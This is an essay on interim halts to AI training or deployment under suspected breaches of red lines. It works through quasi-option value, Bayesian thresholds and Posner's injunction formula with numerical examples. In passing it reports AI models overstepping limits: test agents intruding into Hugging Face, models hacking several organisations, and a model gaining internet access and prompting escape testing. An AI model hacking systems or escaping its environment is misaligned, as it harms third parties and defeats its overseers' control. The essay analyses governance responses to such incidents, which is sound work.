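# Irreversibility and Quasi-Option Value as a Case for Interim AI Halts

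## What is an interim AI halt, and why does irreversibility matter to it?

An interim AI halt is a temporary stop to one AI activity, such as training a model, releasing it or letting it use the internet, while somebody investigates a suspected breach. A breach is suspected when there are credible signs, but not proof, that an AI developer has crossed an agreed prohibition, or red line. Other fields have long used similar stops. A court can issue an injunction before it has heard the whole case, and a regulator can ground an aircraft type before anyone knows why one of them crashed. The decision-maker acts on suspicion because proof may come too late to be useful. Economists formalized this reasoning in 1974 for projects such as clearing a forest, and it applies to AI under certain conditions.

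The prohibition can be set out in a treaty, a law or a developer's own published policy. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a possible treaty under which states would forbid training runs above a set amount of computing power, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and verify one another's compliance. A suspected breach might then involve a missing shipment of chips, or a data centre that appears to be training a model when its operator has declared another use. No such treaty is in force, and the commitments developers have made instead are mostly voluntary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a key part of their safety frameworks is a set of if-then commitments (if a model reaches some dangerous capability, then the developer takes some step), and in at least one framework the step for the critical tier is to halt further development.

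### Deciding before the facts are in

Establishing a breach takes time. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and stopped an intrusion into its systems without knowing where it came from; OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, traced it to its own test agents four days later, as Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop*. Four days is quick. The chronology in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* has slower cases. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, went through 141,000 evaluation runs before it announced that Claude had hacked three organisations, and Google reported only in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. (Google disclosed this after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, so not all of those four months need have gone into finding out.)

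If the activity continues in the meantime, the damage may continue too. Whoever has the power to stop it can fail to do so when they should, or stop it needlessly. Perez finds both errors even with a control as simple as the red stop button beside an escalator. Bystanders can fail to press it when someone is caught in the steps, or press it for no reason and injure the riders. The hazard on an escalator is easy to see, but with AI the evidence may be a log file, an automated alert or an outside researcher's report, and experts can disagree about what it shows.

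Existing rules give the decision-maker little guidance. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments across the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven had binding requirements to stop anything, and none fully specified when operation may resume. He also had two language models code about 1,200 incidents of AI harm, and in roughly eighty percent of them nobody stopped the system. These were cases of harm, not of suspected breach, and the coding depends on the models' accuracy, but stopping appears to be rare. Company policies can be just as vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one in which the developer promises to "pause development when necessary", and argues that the developer should settle in advance what triggers the pause.

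OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a more exact rule. When the company's monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is an interim halt on suspicion alone, decided by the developer's own staff, with the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

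### What a halt can stop

A halt can be much narrower than stopping all AI development. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it had also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume.

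*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes restrictions on training from restrictions on inference (running an existing model) and post-training (adjusting a model after its main training). Choosing the wrong restriction can make a halt useless. If a developer has already trained a dangerous model, a halt on training doesn't stop the developer from running it.

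A halt can also take one finished model out of use. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because it feared that hostile users could get round the model's safeguards. Anthropic then withdrew the model from everyone, as Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The episode followed the sequence of an interim halt, although no agreed red line was at issue, and access returned on 1 July after a review. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the review found that the suspected technique for getting round the safeguards exposed no capability unique to the model.

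### Interim halt, final ban, general pause

An interim halt stops an activity on the suspicion that it crosses the threshold for a ban, and lasts until an investigation ends in either permission to continue or a final ban. A final ban requires a finding that the activity crosses that threshold, and is meant to last. The usual reason for allowing an interim halt on weaker evidence is that it takes less away from the developer.

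A general pause covers a whole field rather than one developer's activity, and it can start without anyone having broken a rule. The terms are not settled. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, the main goal of a "halt" is to stop the advance of AI capabilities worldwide, which is a general pause, but the paper adds that the same mechanisms would help stop specific dangerous activities.

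One can reject a general pause and still accept interim halts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first and because its benefits are great. The argument about benefits is much weaker against a two-week stop to one training run, which would delay them only slightly. The argument about rivals weakens less. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He also announced that Anthropic was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. That delay is not an interim halt, because by his account no specific incident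 or concern prompted it.

### Expected value and new evidence

Weighing the two errors calls for some way to compare outcomes that may or may not happen. The standard one is expected value: multiply each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Take a training run that will gain 100 if it is lawful and lose 500 if it is in breach, in whatever units one likes, and put the chance of a breach at 10%:

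$$\text{expected gain} = 0.9 \times 100 = 90$$

$$\text{expected loss} = 0.1 \times 500 = 50$$

The run is worth 40 on average, so someone who had to decide once and for all would let it go ahead, despite a one-in-ten chance of a very bad result.

Where does a figure like 10% come from? Suppose that of every 1,000 training runs 10 are in breach, and that an automated alert goes off in 9 of those 10 but also in 81 of the 990 lawful ones. That makes 90 alerts, 9 of them real, so an alert raises the probability of a breach from 1% to 10%. The general rule is Bayes' theorem, where $B$ is the breach and $E$ the evidence:

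$$P(B \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid B)\,P(B)}{P(E \mid B)\,P(B) + P(E \mid \text{not } B)\,(1 - P(B))}$$

An alert from a system that catches nine in ten breaches is still far from proof of a breach, because lawful runs are so much more common that false alarms outnumber true ones nine to one.

An investigation updates the probability of a breach again, now starting from 10%. Suppose investigators read the run's logs, and find something incriminating in 80% of breaches and 20% of lawful runs. If they find something, the probability rises to 0.08/0.26, or about 31%. If they find nothing, it falls to 0.02/0.74, just under 3%. With the same gains and losses as before, the run is worth about −85 if they find something and about +84 if they don't, so the decision would depend on what they find.

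Before the logs come in, nobody knows whether they will strengthen or weaken the suspicion. The two possible updated estimates, weighted by how likely each is, average exactly the 10% the investigators started from. So a decision-maker can order a halt without expecting the suspicion to turn out to be right. The information is worth having because it allows a different choice in each case.

All this assumes that someone can estimate the probability of a breach, which is a strong assumption for rare and novel events. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on irreversible decisions in a guide to cost-benefit analysis from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), acknowledges that the probabilities of catastrophic outcomes may be entirely unknown. It adds that waiting can still help if it reveals something about them.

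### Same expected harm, different acts

A calculation that treats a decision as final ignores whether anyone can change course later. Suppose a developer has a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model would do 50 units of damage a month for ten months. The developer can offer the model through its own servers or publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. If nobody intervenes, the expected harm is 10% of 500 units, or 50, either way.

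Now suppose an investigation establishes after one month whether the model is dangerous. A developer that kept the model on its own servers can switch it off if it is dangerous, which limits the worst case to one month's damage and reduces the expected harm to 5. A developer that published the weights cannot act on the finding, so its expected harm is still 50.

The whole gap of 45 comes from being able to act on what the investigation finds. It does not depend on risk aversion, since both developers consider only average outcomes. The example also suggests that a halt is worth most before a step that can't be undone. The hosted model could stay up during the investigation at an expected harm of 5, which may well be less than the loss from taking it down. But the investigation is useful for the weights only if the developer waits for the result before publishing them. Economists call the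 extra value of delaying an irreversible step quasi-option value. According to the OECD chapter, most people would be more careful about losing something for good than about losing something they could recreate.

### What the argument depends on

The case for an interim halt depends largely on whether continuing AI development is irreversible. Barnett sorts the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how hard they would be to reverse. He counts tampering with chip monitoring as reversible, and the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Many cases fall in between. In the OECD's example, a cleared forest may grow back and look much the same but have a different ecology. A training run that its developer can still abandon next week may have done nothing permanent.

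A halt must also give people a chance to learn something, because, as the OECD chapter points out, delay gains nothing if their ignorance can't be resolved. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them got limited access to the internet. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This is OpenAI's own account, but the discoveries were specific enough to lead to software patches. Other facts about a model may come out only when it runs, in which case a halt cuts off the evidence that investigators want.

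A halt may itself be partly irreversible. The OECD chapter finds two irreversibilities in climate policy, since warming is permanent and money invested in preventing it can't be recovered. A developer that stops for a month may likewise never recover what it loses. Anthropic told prospective investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). If such losses are large and lasting, the value of keeping options open is a reason against a halt as well as for one.

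What a halt achieves also depends partly on what competitors do in the meantime. Barnett notes that a state that slows its AI development alone risks falling behind its rivals. Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A halt of a few weeks is shorter than those leads, though not by much. If a rival publishes the weights of an equally dangerous model in the third week, investigators can still find out whether the halted developer broke the rules, but their answer no longer determines whether a model that dangerous becomes public.

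## What did Arrow, Fisher and Henry show?

Quasi-option value goes back to two 1974 papers about land use. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied activities whose environmental costs are uncertain. Earlier studies of pollution damage had tended to treat such costs as certain. Arrow and Fisher showed that in some important cases the uncertainty in itself lowers the activity's net benefits, and that an efficient policy will then usually restrict the activity somewhat.

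Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered whether planners should destroy public forests to build a ring road around Paris. A common method is to replace every uncertain quantity with its expected value and pick the plan with the highest total. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible choices more often than they should, and he called this the irreversibility effect. It holds even for risk-neutral planners, who care only about the average outcome. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, remarked that the method may seem irrational, but that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, had used it.

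A planner may not know what a development would destroy. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, give the example of a grass related to corn that had recently been discovered in a remote part of Mexico slated for development. The grass is perennial, so a successful hybrid with corn could spare farmers the cost of preparing the ground and sowing every year. Fisher and Krutilla put the possible savings in the United States at about $4 billion a year, a figure they call highly conjectural. If the development had come first, it would probably have destroyed the plant before anyone knew it existed.

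### The two-period model

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate the 1974 problem in simpler notation. A planner decides now, and again later, whether to develop a tract of wild land. Development is irreversible, so a planner who develops now has no choice later. The planner knows what each choice is worth now but not what it will be worth later, and wants the highest expected benefit over both periods. This assumes risk neutrality, which is less restrictive than it sounds because one can measure the benefits in units that already reflect a dislike of risk.

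Fisher and Hanemann also let benefits rise in proportion to the area developed, so that the best plan is always to develop either everything or nothing. (When the planner can choose any degree of development in between, some of the conclusions need modifying, as Hanemann (1989) found in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*.)

They also stress the importance of their assumption that the planner learns equally much whether or not the land is developed. This seems reasonable for wild land, because people learn about a plant's medicinal properties by finding and studying it, not by clearing its habitat. The assumption is much less safe for AI, where some evidence may come only from running the system.

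### The result, step by step

Let $d = 1$ if the planner develops the land now and $d = 0$ if the planner preserves it for now. $B_1(d)$ is the benefit in the present period. The later benefit depends on some unknown fact $\theta$, such as whether the wild grass will yield a useful hybrid. It is $B_2(1,\theta)$ if the land is developed by then and $B_2(0,\theta)$ if it is still wild. $E$ is the expected value over the possible values of $\theta$.

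The value of developing now is

$$V(1) = B_1(1) + E[B_2(1,\theta)]$$

This is the same whether or not the planner later learns $\theta$, because nothing remains to be decided.

Preserving leaves a decision for later. A planner who will have learned nothing by then can only compare the two averages and take the higher one:

$$V^*(0) = B_1(0) + \max\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\ E[B_2(1,\theta)]\}$$

A planner who will have learned $\theta$ can choose the better use of the land in each case, so the average comes after the choice:

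$$\hat V(0) = B_1(0) + E[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\ B_2(1,\theta)\}]$$

The two expressions differ only in the order of "average" and "choose the best". For any particular $\theta$, the better of the two uses is at least as good as either one. So the average of the better uses is at least as high as the average for always preserving, and at least as high as the average for always developing. It must then be at least as high as the larger of those two averages, which gives

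$$\hat V(0) \ge V^*(0)$$

This is a special case of Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages. The difference between the two sides is quasi-option value, in the form that Hanemann gave it:

$$\text{quasi-option value} = \hat V(0) - V^*(0)$$

In words, it is the value of preserving when the planner will use later information, minus the value of preserving when the planner won't.

The prospect of learning therefore raises the value of preserving the land but does not change the value of developing it. Anyone who would preserve the land even if they expected to learn nothing should still preserve it, and some who would have developed it should now wait. This is the irreversibility effect for an all-or-nothing choice.

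Quasi-option value does not always justify waiting, because it can be too small to outweigh the benefits of developing today. It is zero if developing is the better use of the land for every possible $\theta$, since the planner will then develop whatever the research finds. Likewise, an investigation into an AI developer has no value of this kind if everyone involved would resume the activity whatever it found.

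The "quasi" in "quasi-option value" distinguishes it from an older concept. Fisher explains that economists already used "option value" for a quantity that depends on risk aversion and can be positive or negative. The quantity in the 1974 papers is never negative and does not require risk aversion. Later writers often dropped the "quasi", which causes some confusion.

According to the OECD chapter, the size of quasi-option value is an empirical question. Fisher and Hanemann made a partly hypothetical estimate for the Mexican grass, based on a simplified version of published estimates of US corn supply and demand. They assumed that preservation had a 25% chance of bringing any benefit, up to $6.82 billion, and that development had a 90% chance, up to $7 billion. The expected later benefit is then $0.763 billion for preserving and $3.111 billion for developing.

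A planner who ignored learning would develop the land if development had any advantage today. A planner who expected to learn would develop it only if that advantage exceeded the quasi-option value of $0.328 billion. This is about a tenth of the expected later benefit from development, so it would stop a marginal project but not a very profitable one. The estimate is only as reliable as the probabilities, which Fisher and Hanemann assumed.

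People seem to respond to the prospect of learning roughly as they should under Henry's result. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested how people's choices change when they can expect more information, and report strong support for the effect. Because this is evidence about how people behave, the case that they should behave this way still rests on Henry's proof.

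### The worked case

The training run discussed earlier has a 10% chance of being in breach, and it gains 100 if it is lawful and loses 500 if it is in breach. Suppose that continuing the run during the investigation gains a further 10, whatever the investigators find, but that once the run continues, nobody can prevent the later gain or loss. Continuing the run then corresponds to developing the land, and halting it corresponds to preserving the land.

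A developer that continues gets the 10 and takes its chances:

$$V(1) = 10 + 0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 500 = 10 + 90 - 50 = 50$$

A developer that halts and learns nothing has given up the 10 and faces the same uncertain run as before. The run is still worth 40 on average, which is better than abandoning it, so the developer resumes:

$$V^*(0) = \max\{0,\ 90 - 50\} = 40$$

This halt has achieved nothing except the loss of 10.

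If the investigation settles the question with certainty, the developer resumes in the nine cases out of ten where the run is lawful and abandons it in the tenth, which then yields 0 instead of −500:

$$\hat V(0) = 0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 0 = 90$$

Halting is now worth 90 and continuing is worth 50, so the developer should halt, even though the run has a positive expected value whether it continues now or resumes later.

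The quasi-option value is $90 - 40 = 50$. Write $p$ for the chance of breach, $G$ for the gain from a lawful run and $L$ for the loss from a breach, and it has a simple general form:

$$\text{quasi-option value} = (1-p)G - \max\{0,\ (1-p)G - pL\} = \min\{pL,\ (1-p)G\}$$

The reason is that information is worth only the mistakes it prevents. If an uninformed developer would resume the run, its possible mistake is to resume one that is in breach, and learning saves it the expected loss $pL$. If an uninformed developer would abandon the run, its possible mistake is to abandon a lawful one, and learning recovers the expected gain $(1-p)G$. In the worked case $pL$ is 50 and $(1-p)G$ is 90, so the uninformed developer would resume, and the quasi-option value is 50. (Continuing also happens to be worth 50, but that is a coincidence. If running on gained 15, continuing would be worth 55 and the quasi-option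 value would still be 50.)

When a project looks worthwhile on average, as it does here, Fisher and Hanemann compare only the present-period net benefits of each choice and add the quasi-option value to the one that keeps the decision open. The halt loses 10 now and gains 50 through learning, so it is ahead by 40.

The figure of 90 holds only if the investigation always gives the right answer. With less conclusive evidence, halting would be worth between 40 and 90, and it would beat continuing only if the evidence were good enough to raise that value above 50.

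### A second option value

Economists who study business investment have a similar concept. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, points out that most investment spending is a sunk cost, which the firm can't get back, but that a firm can often put it off while it learns more about prices, costs and markets. In their 1994 book on the subject, Avinash Dixit and Pindyck compare two firms with the same opportunity. One can invest now or wait, and the other must invest now or never. The Dixit-Pindyck option value is the difference between the best that each can expect. In the notation above it is

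$$\max\{\hat V(0),\ V(1)\} - \max\{V(1),\ V(\text{never})\}$$

where $V(\text{never})$ is the value of dropping the project for good. For the training run, dropping it is worth 0, so the Dixit-Pindyck option value is $90 - 50 = 40$.

So one concept gives 50 and the other 40, for the same run and the same investigation. A fee makes the difference easier to see. Suppose the investigators charge for their answer. A developer that has already halted and can't change its mind until the investigation period ends would get 40 without the answer and 90 with it, so it should pay up to 50. A developer that hasn't halted yet would simply continue if it couldn't have the answer, and get 50. It should pay only up to 40. Quasi-option value measures the worth of the information to a developer that is already waiting, while the Dixit-Pindyck value also takes account of what the developer gives up by waiting.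 (Fisher and Hanemann in fact suggested estimating quasi-option value by asking decision-makers what they would pay for information, on condition that they kept the choice open.)

Fisher argued that the Dixit-Pindyck option value and quasi-option value are equivalent. He put the benefits of developing and preserving land into the Dixit-Pindyck formula and subtracted the value without learning from the value with learning. After he cancelled the terms that both contained, exactly the quasi-option value remained. His intuitive reason was that being able to postpone a decision has value only because one learns something in the meantime, and learning has value only because one can still postpone.

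Mensink and Requate (2003) replied, in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Values Are Not Equivalent*, that the proof was flawed. The cancelling works only if waiting is the best choice both with and without learning. In the worked case it isn't. With learning the developer should halt, which is worth 90, but without learning it should continue, which is worth 50 and not the 40 from an uninformed halt. Mensink and Requate split the Dixit-Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and a pure postponement value, which is what a delay is worth when nobody learns anything from it:

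$$\text{pure postponement value} = V^*(0) - V(1) = 40 - 50 = -10$$

The Dixit-Pindyck value is then $50 - 10 = 40$. The pure postponement value is negative here because a developer that delays and learns nothing loses 10.

Fisher was still right in some cases. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, point out that the two values can coincide when even an uninformed planner would wait, a possibility Mensink and Requate had left out. If the chance of breach were 20%, continuing would be worth $10 + 80 - 100 = -10$, so an uninformed developer would stop the run and never resume it, and both option values would be 80.

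*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) gives a relation that covers all these cases. It adds the simple option value, which is the value of being able to carry out the project later, without learning anything, compared with never carrying it out. For the training run this is 40. A developer should halt if the quasi-option value and the simple option value together exceed the project's net present value, which is the expected value of going ahead now compared with never doing so. Here the sum is $50 + 40 = 90$ and the net present value is 50. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the sum minus the net present value, or 40, as long as that difference is positive and the project is worth doing at all. If the difference is negative, the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero, because nobody is obliged to use an option to wait.

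Under Traeger's rule, the halt is ahead by 40. Someone who compared the quasi-option value directly with the net present value would find 50 on each side and wrongly conclude that it hardly matters whether the developer halts. A halted project can still go ahead later, so halting does not give up the whole net present value of 50.

The table compares the worked case with two variants. In one, continuing to run during the investigation gains 60 instead of 10. In the other, the chance of breach is 20%.

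| | Worked case | Running on gains 60 | 20% chance of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 50 | 100 | −10 |
| Halt, learn nothing | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Halt, learn everything | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| Quasi-option value | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Dixit-Pindyck option value | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| Better choice | Halt | Continue | Halt |

If continuing gains 60, it is the better choice, even though the quasi-option value is as large as before. A positive quasi-option value is therefore not a sufficient reason to halt. It shows that the information would be useful to a developer that had stopped, but the developer still has to consider what it would lose by stopping.

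Delay can be costly even if the developer loses no income during the halt. In one of Traeger's examples, an investment costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances, so investing now yields an average net gain of 1. An investor who waits one period learns which it will be, but values next period's costs and payoffs at only a fraction of today's. If the fraction is 0.9, waiting is worth $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 3 = 1.35$, which is more than investing now. If it is 0.6, waiting is worth only 0.9. Waiting is better when the fraction is above two-thirds. An AI developer in a fast-moving market may discount delayed projects heavily, in which case a long halt costs it more than the income it misses.

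Traeger thinks the Dixit-Pindyck value is probably the more straightforward decision rule, because a positive value means wait, and that quasi-option value and simple option value together give more insight into the trade-offs. That seems right for interim halts as well. A decision-maker who only has to choose whether to halt can use the Dixit-Pindyck value of 40. But a dispute over a halt is likely to be about how much the investigators will learn, which the quasi-option value of 50 measures separately from the 10 lost by halting.

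### Counting the same gain twice

When an activity is irreversible, quasi-option value should be added to the calculated value of a halt only if the calculation leaves out learning. In that case halting is worth 40, and adding the quasi-option value of 50 gives the correct 90. A calculation that includes learning already gives 90, so there is nothing to add. The quasi-option value measures the gain from learning, which exists only because the developer will abandon the run if the investigators find a breach.

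Adding the 50 anyway gives 140, which can't be right because a developer that halts gains at most 100, even if the run turns out to be lawful. Adding both option values to the value of the uninformed halt gives $40 + 50 + 40 = 130$, which is also more than 100. The option value of 40 is the same 50 minus the 10 lost by halting, not a separate benefit.

Counting quasi-option value twice does no harm in the worked case, because halting is the better choice anyway. But if running on gains 60, continuing is worth 100 and halting 90, so the developer should continue. Adding an irreversibility premium of 50 to the 90 makes halting appear better, by 140 to 100, and the developer wrongly stops the run. The error always favours the halt because quasi-option value is never negative. It could easily happen if one team estimated the value of an investigation and another then added a general margin of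 caution for irreversible steps.

A decision-maker may still have good reason to be more cautious than these averages suggest. For example, someone who thinks a loss of 500 is more than five times as bad as a gain of 100 is good can count the loss as 800. Continuing is then worth 20 instead of 50, halting with full learning is still worth 90, and the quasi-option value rises to 80. The calculation needs no separate premium for caution because the larger figure for the loss already includes it.

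## How strong must a suspicion be before a halt is worth its cost?

In the worked case, a 10% chance of a breach justifies a halt, provided the investigation gives the right answer. A weaker suspicion might also justify one, while a less reliable investigation might not. The suspicion threshold is the probability of a breach above which halting has a higher expected value than continuing. It depends on the stakes and on what the investigators are likely to find out.

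Write $g$ for the gain from running on during the investigation, which is 10. As before, $p$ is the chance of breach, $G$ the gain of 100 from a lawful run and $L$ the loss of 500 from a breach. A developer that continues can expect $g + (1-p)G - pL$. A developer that halts and learns the truth resumes only if the run is lawful, and can expect $(1-p)G$. Halting is better when

$$(1-p)G > g + (1-p)G - pL, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad pL > g$$

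The threshold is therefore $g/L = 10/500$, or 2%. The gain of 100 cancels out because a lawful run earns it with or without a halt, so the halt is worthwhile if it prevents more expected loss than the 10 it costs.

Suppose a regulator suspects fifty runs and one of them is in breach. Halting all fifty gives up 10 per run, or 500 in total, and prevents one loss of 500, so the regulator breaks even. Forty-nine of the halted runs were lawful. Even when a regulator applies a 2% threshold correctly, most halts near it will turn out to have been unnecessary, so a record of false alarms is not by itself evidence that the threshold is too low.

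Now suppose the investigation will reveal nothing. A halt followed by a restart then just loses 10, so stopping makes sense only if the run should never resume, and the developer has to compare continuing with zero:

$$g + (1-p)G - pL < 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{g+G}{G+L} = \frac{110}{600} \approx 18.3\%$$

At that point the "interim" halt is really a final ban, and the whole 110 that a lawful run would earn counts against it. (There is a small oddity just below the threshold. Without the extra 10, the run stops being worthwhile at 100/600, or 16.7%. At 17%, a developer that has already halted should give up the run, but one that hasn't halted should carry on.)

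### Investigations that make mistakes

Most investigations reveal something without settling the matter, and they can miss a breach or incriminate a lawful run. Let $d$ be the share of breaches that the investigation detects and $f$ the share of lawful runs that it incriminates.

Take an investigation that detects 80% of breaches and has a 10% rate of false alarms, and start from a 10% suspicion. The result is incriminating in 8% of cases because of a real breach and in another 9% because of a false alarm. An incriminating result therefore raises the probability of a breach to 8/17, or 47%, and the developer should abandon the run. A clean result lowers it to about 2.4%, and the developer should resume. The halt is worth

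$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 500 = 81 - 10 = 71$$

Continuing is worth 50, so the halt is still clearly better.

If the investigation detects only 50% of breaches and has a 20% false alarm rate, the halt is worth $72 - 25 = 47$, and the developer should continue. A developer that halted and learned nothing would get 40, so the investigation adds 7, which doesn't make up for the 10 lost by halting. It adds so little because the evidence is weak. An incriminating result raises the probability of a breach only to 22%, not far above the 16.7% at which the run stops being worthwhile.

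In general, when the developer will act on the findings, halting is better if

$$p\,d\,L > g + (1-p)\,f\,G$$

The left side is the loss that the investigation can be expected to prevent. The right side is the gain given up during the halt, plus the expected loss from abandoning lawful runs by mistake. Solving for $p$ gives the threshold:

$$p > \frac{g + fG}{dL + fG}$$

The threshold can't exceed 18.3%, because above that the developer should stop even without an investigation. The table applies the formula to five investigations, the third of which is the review of a run's logs from the earlier example.

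| Investigation | Value of halting at 10% suspicion | Value of continuing | Suspicion threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 90 | 50 | 2% |
| Detects 80%, false alarms 10% | 71 | 50 | 4.9% |
| Detects 80%, false alarms 20% | 62 | 50 | 7.1% |
| Detects 50%, false alarms 20% | 47 | 50 | 11.1% |
| Reveals nothing | 40 | 50 | 18.3% |

The threshold varies ninefold across the rows even though the stakes are the same, so a rule such as "halt whenever a breach is at least 10% likely" can't be right for all investigations. Whoever decides on a halt has to consider how good the coming evidence will be as well as how good the present evidence is.

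At a 10% suspicion, the condition for halting simplifies to $d > 0.2 + 1.8f$, so each extra percentage point of false alarms requires 1.8 more points of detection. This is because lawful runs are nine times as common as breaches here, and abandoning a lawful run loses 100. An investigation that never incriminates a lawful run is worth halting for if it catches more than a fifth of breaches.

The calculation also assumes that the developer or a regulator will abandon a run after an incriminating result. With 80% detection and 10% false alarms, a run with an incriminating result is still slightly more likely to be lawful than not. If the rules allow a final ban only when a breach is more likely than not, the run will resume whatever the investigators report. The halt is then worth 40, the same as if nobody had learned anything. A demanding standard of proof for a final ban can therefore make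 an interim halt pointless, unless the investigators can use the time to find stronger evidence.

### The rule courts use for interim orders

American judges make a similar decision when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that binds the other side before a trial has settled who is right. The legal scholar John Leubsdorf proposed in 1978 that courts should issue one when doing so minimizes the expected amount of "legally unjustified irreparable harm", as Brooks (2023) summarizes it. Judge Richard Posner turned this into a formula in 1986.

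The case, Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, concerned a maker of surgical staplers that had cut off its American distributor. The distributor sued for breach of contract and got an injunction to keep the contract alive until the trial. Posner reasoned that a judge who has to act on an incomplete record is quite likely to make a mistake, and should choose the course that minimizes the cost of being mistaken. The judge should grant the injunction if

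$$P \times H_P > (1-P) \times H_D$$

where $P$ is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, $H_P$ is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff from wrongly refusing the order, and $H_D$ is the irreparable harm to the defendant from wrongly granting it. Harms to third parties can go on either side. Rearranging gives a threshold:

$$P > \frac{H_D}{H_P + H_D}$$

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and the judge should simply back whoever is more likely to be right.

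For a suspected AI breach, $P$ is the probability of a breach, $H_P$ is the loss of 500 from wrongly letting the run continue, and $H_D$ is the loss from wrongly halting a lawful run. If the run resumes once the investigation clears it, $H_D$ is 10, and a halt is worthwhile when $P$ exceeds 10/510, or about 2%. If the halt ends the project, $H_D$ is 110, and the threshold is 110/610, or about 18%.

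These are almost exactly the thresholds for an investigation that settles everything and one that settles nothing. They differ slightly because a run earns 10 during the investigation even if it is in breach. Subtracting that 10 from the harm of wrongly continuing leaves 490, and the formula then gives exactly 2% and 18.3%. So lawyers and economists arrived at the same rule for these two cases. But the legal formula has no separate term for learning, so the user has to work out how likely a lawful run is to resume and adjust $H_D$ accordingly.

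$P$ is also easy to misapply to an investigation. If trials are reliable, the probability that the plaintiff will win is about the same as the probability that the plaintiff is right, but with an error-prone investigation the two can differ widely. In the examples above, the investigation with 80% detection and 10% false alarms incriminates the developer 17% of the time, and the one with 50% detection and 20% false alarms does so 23% of the time. Using the chance of an incriminating result as $P$ would therefore make the case for halting look stronger when the investigation was worse.

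The formula counts only irreparable harm, so a bond, which is money the plaintiff puts up to compensate the defendant for a wrongful order, can reduce $H_D$. In Posner's case the bond was $5 million. But Brooks notes that, as other scholars have argued, compensation often just changes who bears a loss. If a halt delays useful work, paying the developer doesn't bring back the lost time.

Posner called the formula a distillation of the factors that courts already considered, not a new legal standard, and acknowledged that judges usually can't quantify them. Brooks reports a near-consensus among scholars in favour of the underlying approach, but judges were more hesitant about the algebra. *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* (Mullenix, 1987) found that trial judges were uncertain how to use it. Concurring in the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc.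 v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, Judge Will wrote that the circuit had recently reaffirmed the traditional standards, and that critics thought the formula took too much discretion from trial judges. The formula seems more useful for showing how the considerations fit together than for reaching a decision.

### How far to trust the estimates

A formula for minimizing mistakes can rely on mistaken estimates. Lichtman (2002), in *Uncertainty and the Standard for Preliminary Relief*, pointed out that a court is usually as unsure of the harms as it is of who will win, so it can't use its estimates of harm to protect itself from a bad prediction about the case.

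This is a serious problem for AI, where the estimated loss from a breach may be little better than a guess. If $L$ could be anywhere from 50 to 5,000, the threshold for a conclusive investigation could be anywhere from 20% to 0.2%. Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, quotes a deeper objection from the remedies scholar Douglas Laycock, who thinks these variables aren't single numbers even in theory, because each stands for a range of possible developments. Laycock suggests that judges think in terms such as strong case or weak case, and severe harm or some harm.

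A threshold helps a little because a decision-maker can use it without knowing the exact probability of a breach. With 80% detection and 10% false alarms, they only have to judge whether that probability is above or below about 5%. A range of 10% to 40% is enough to decide, but a range of 1% to 10% includes the threshold, so they would have to settle on a best estimate within it.

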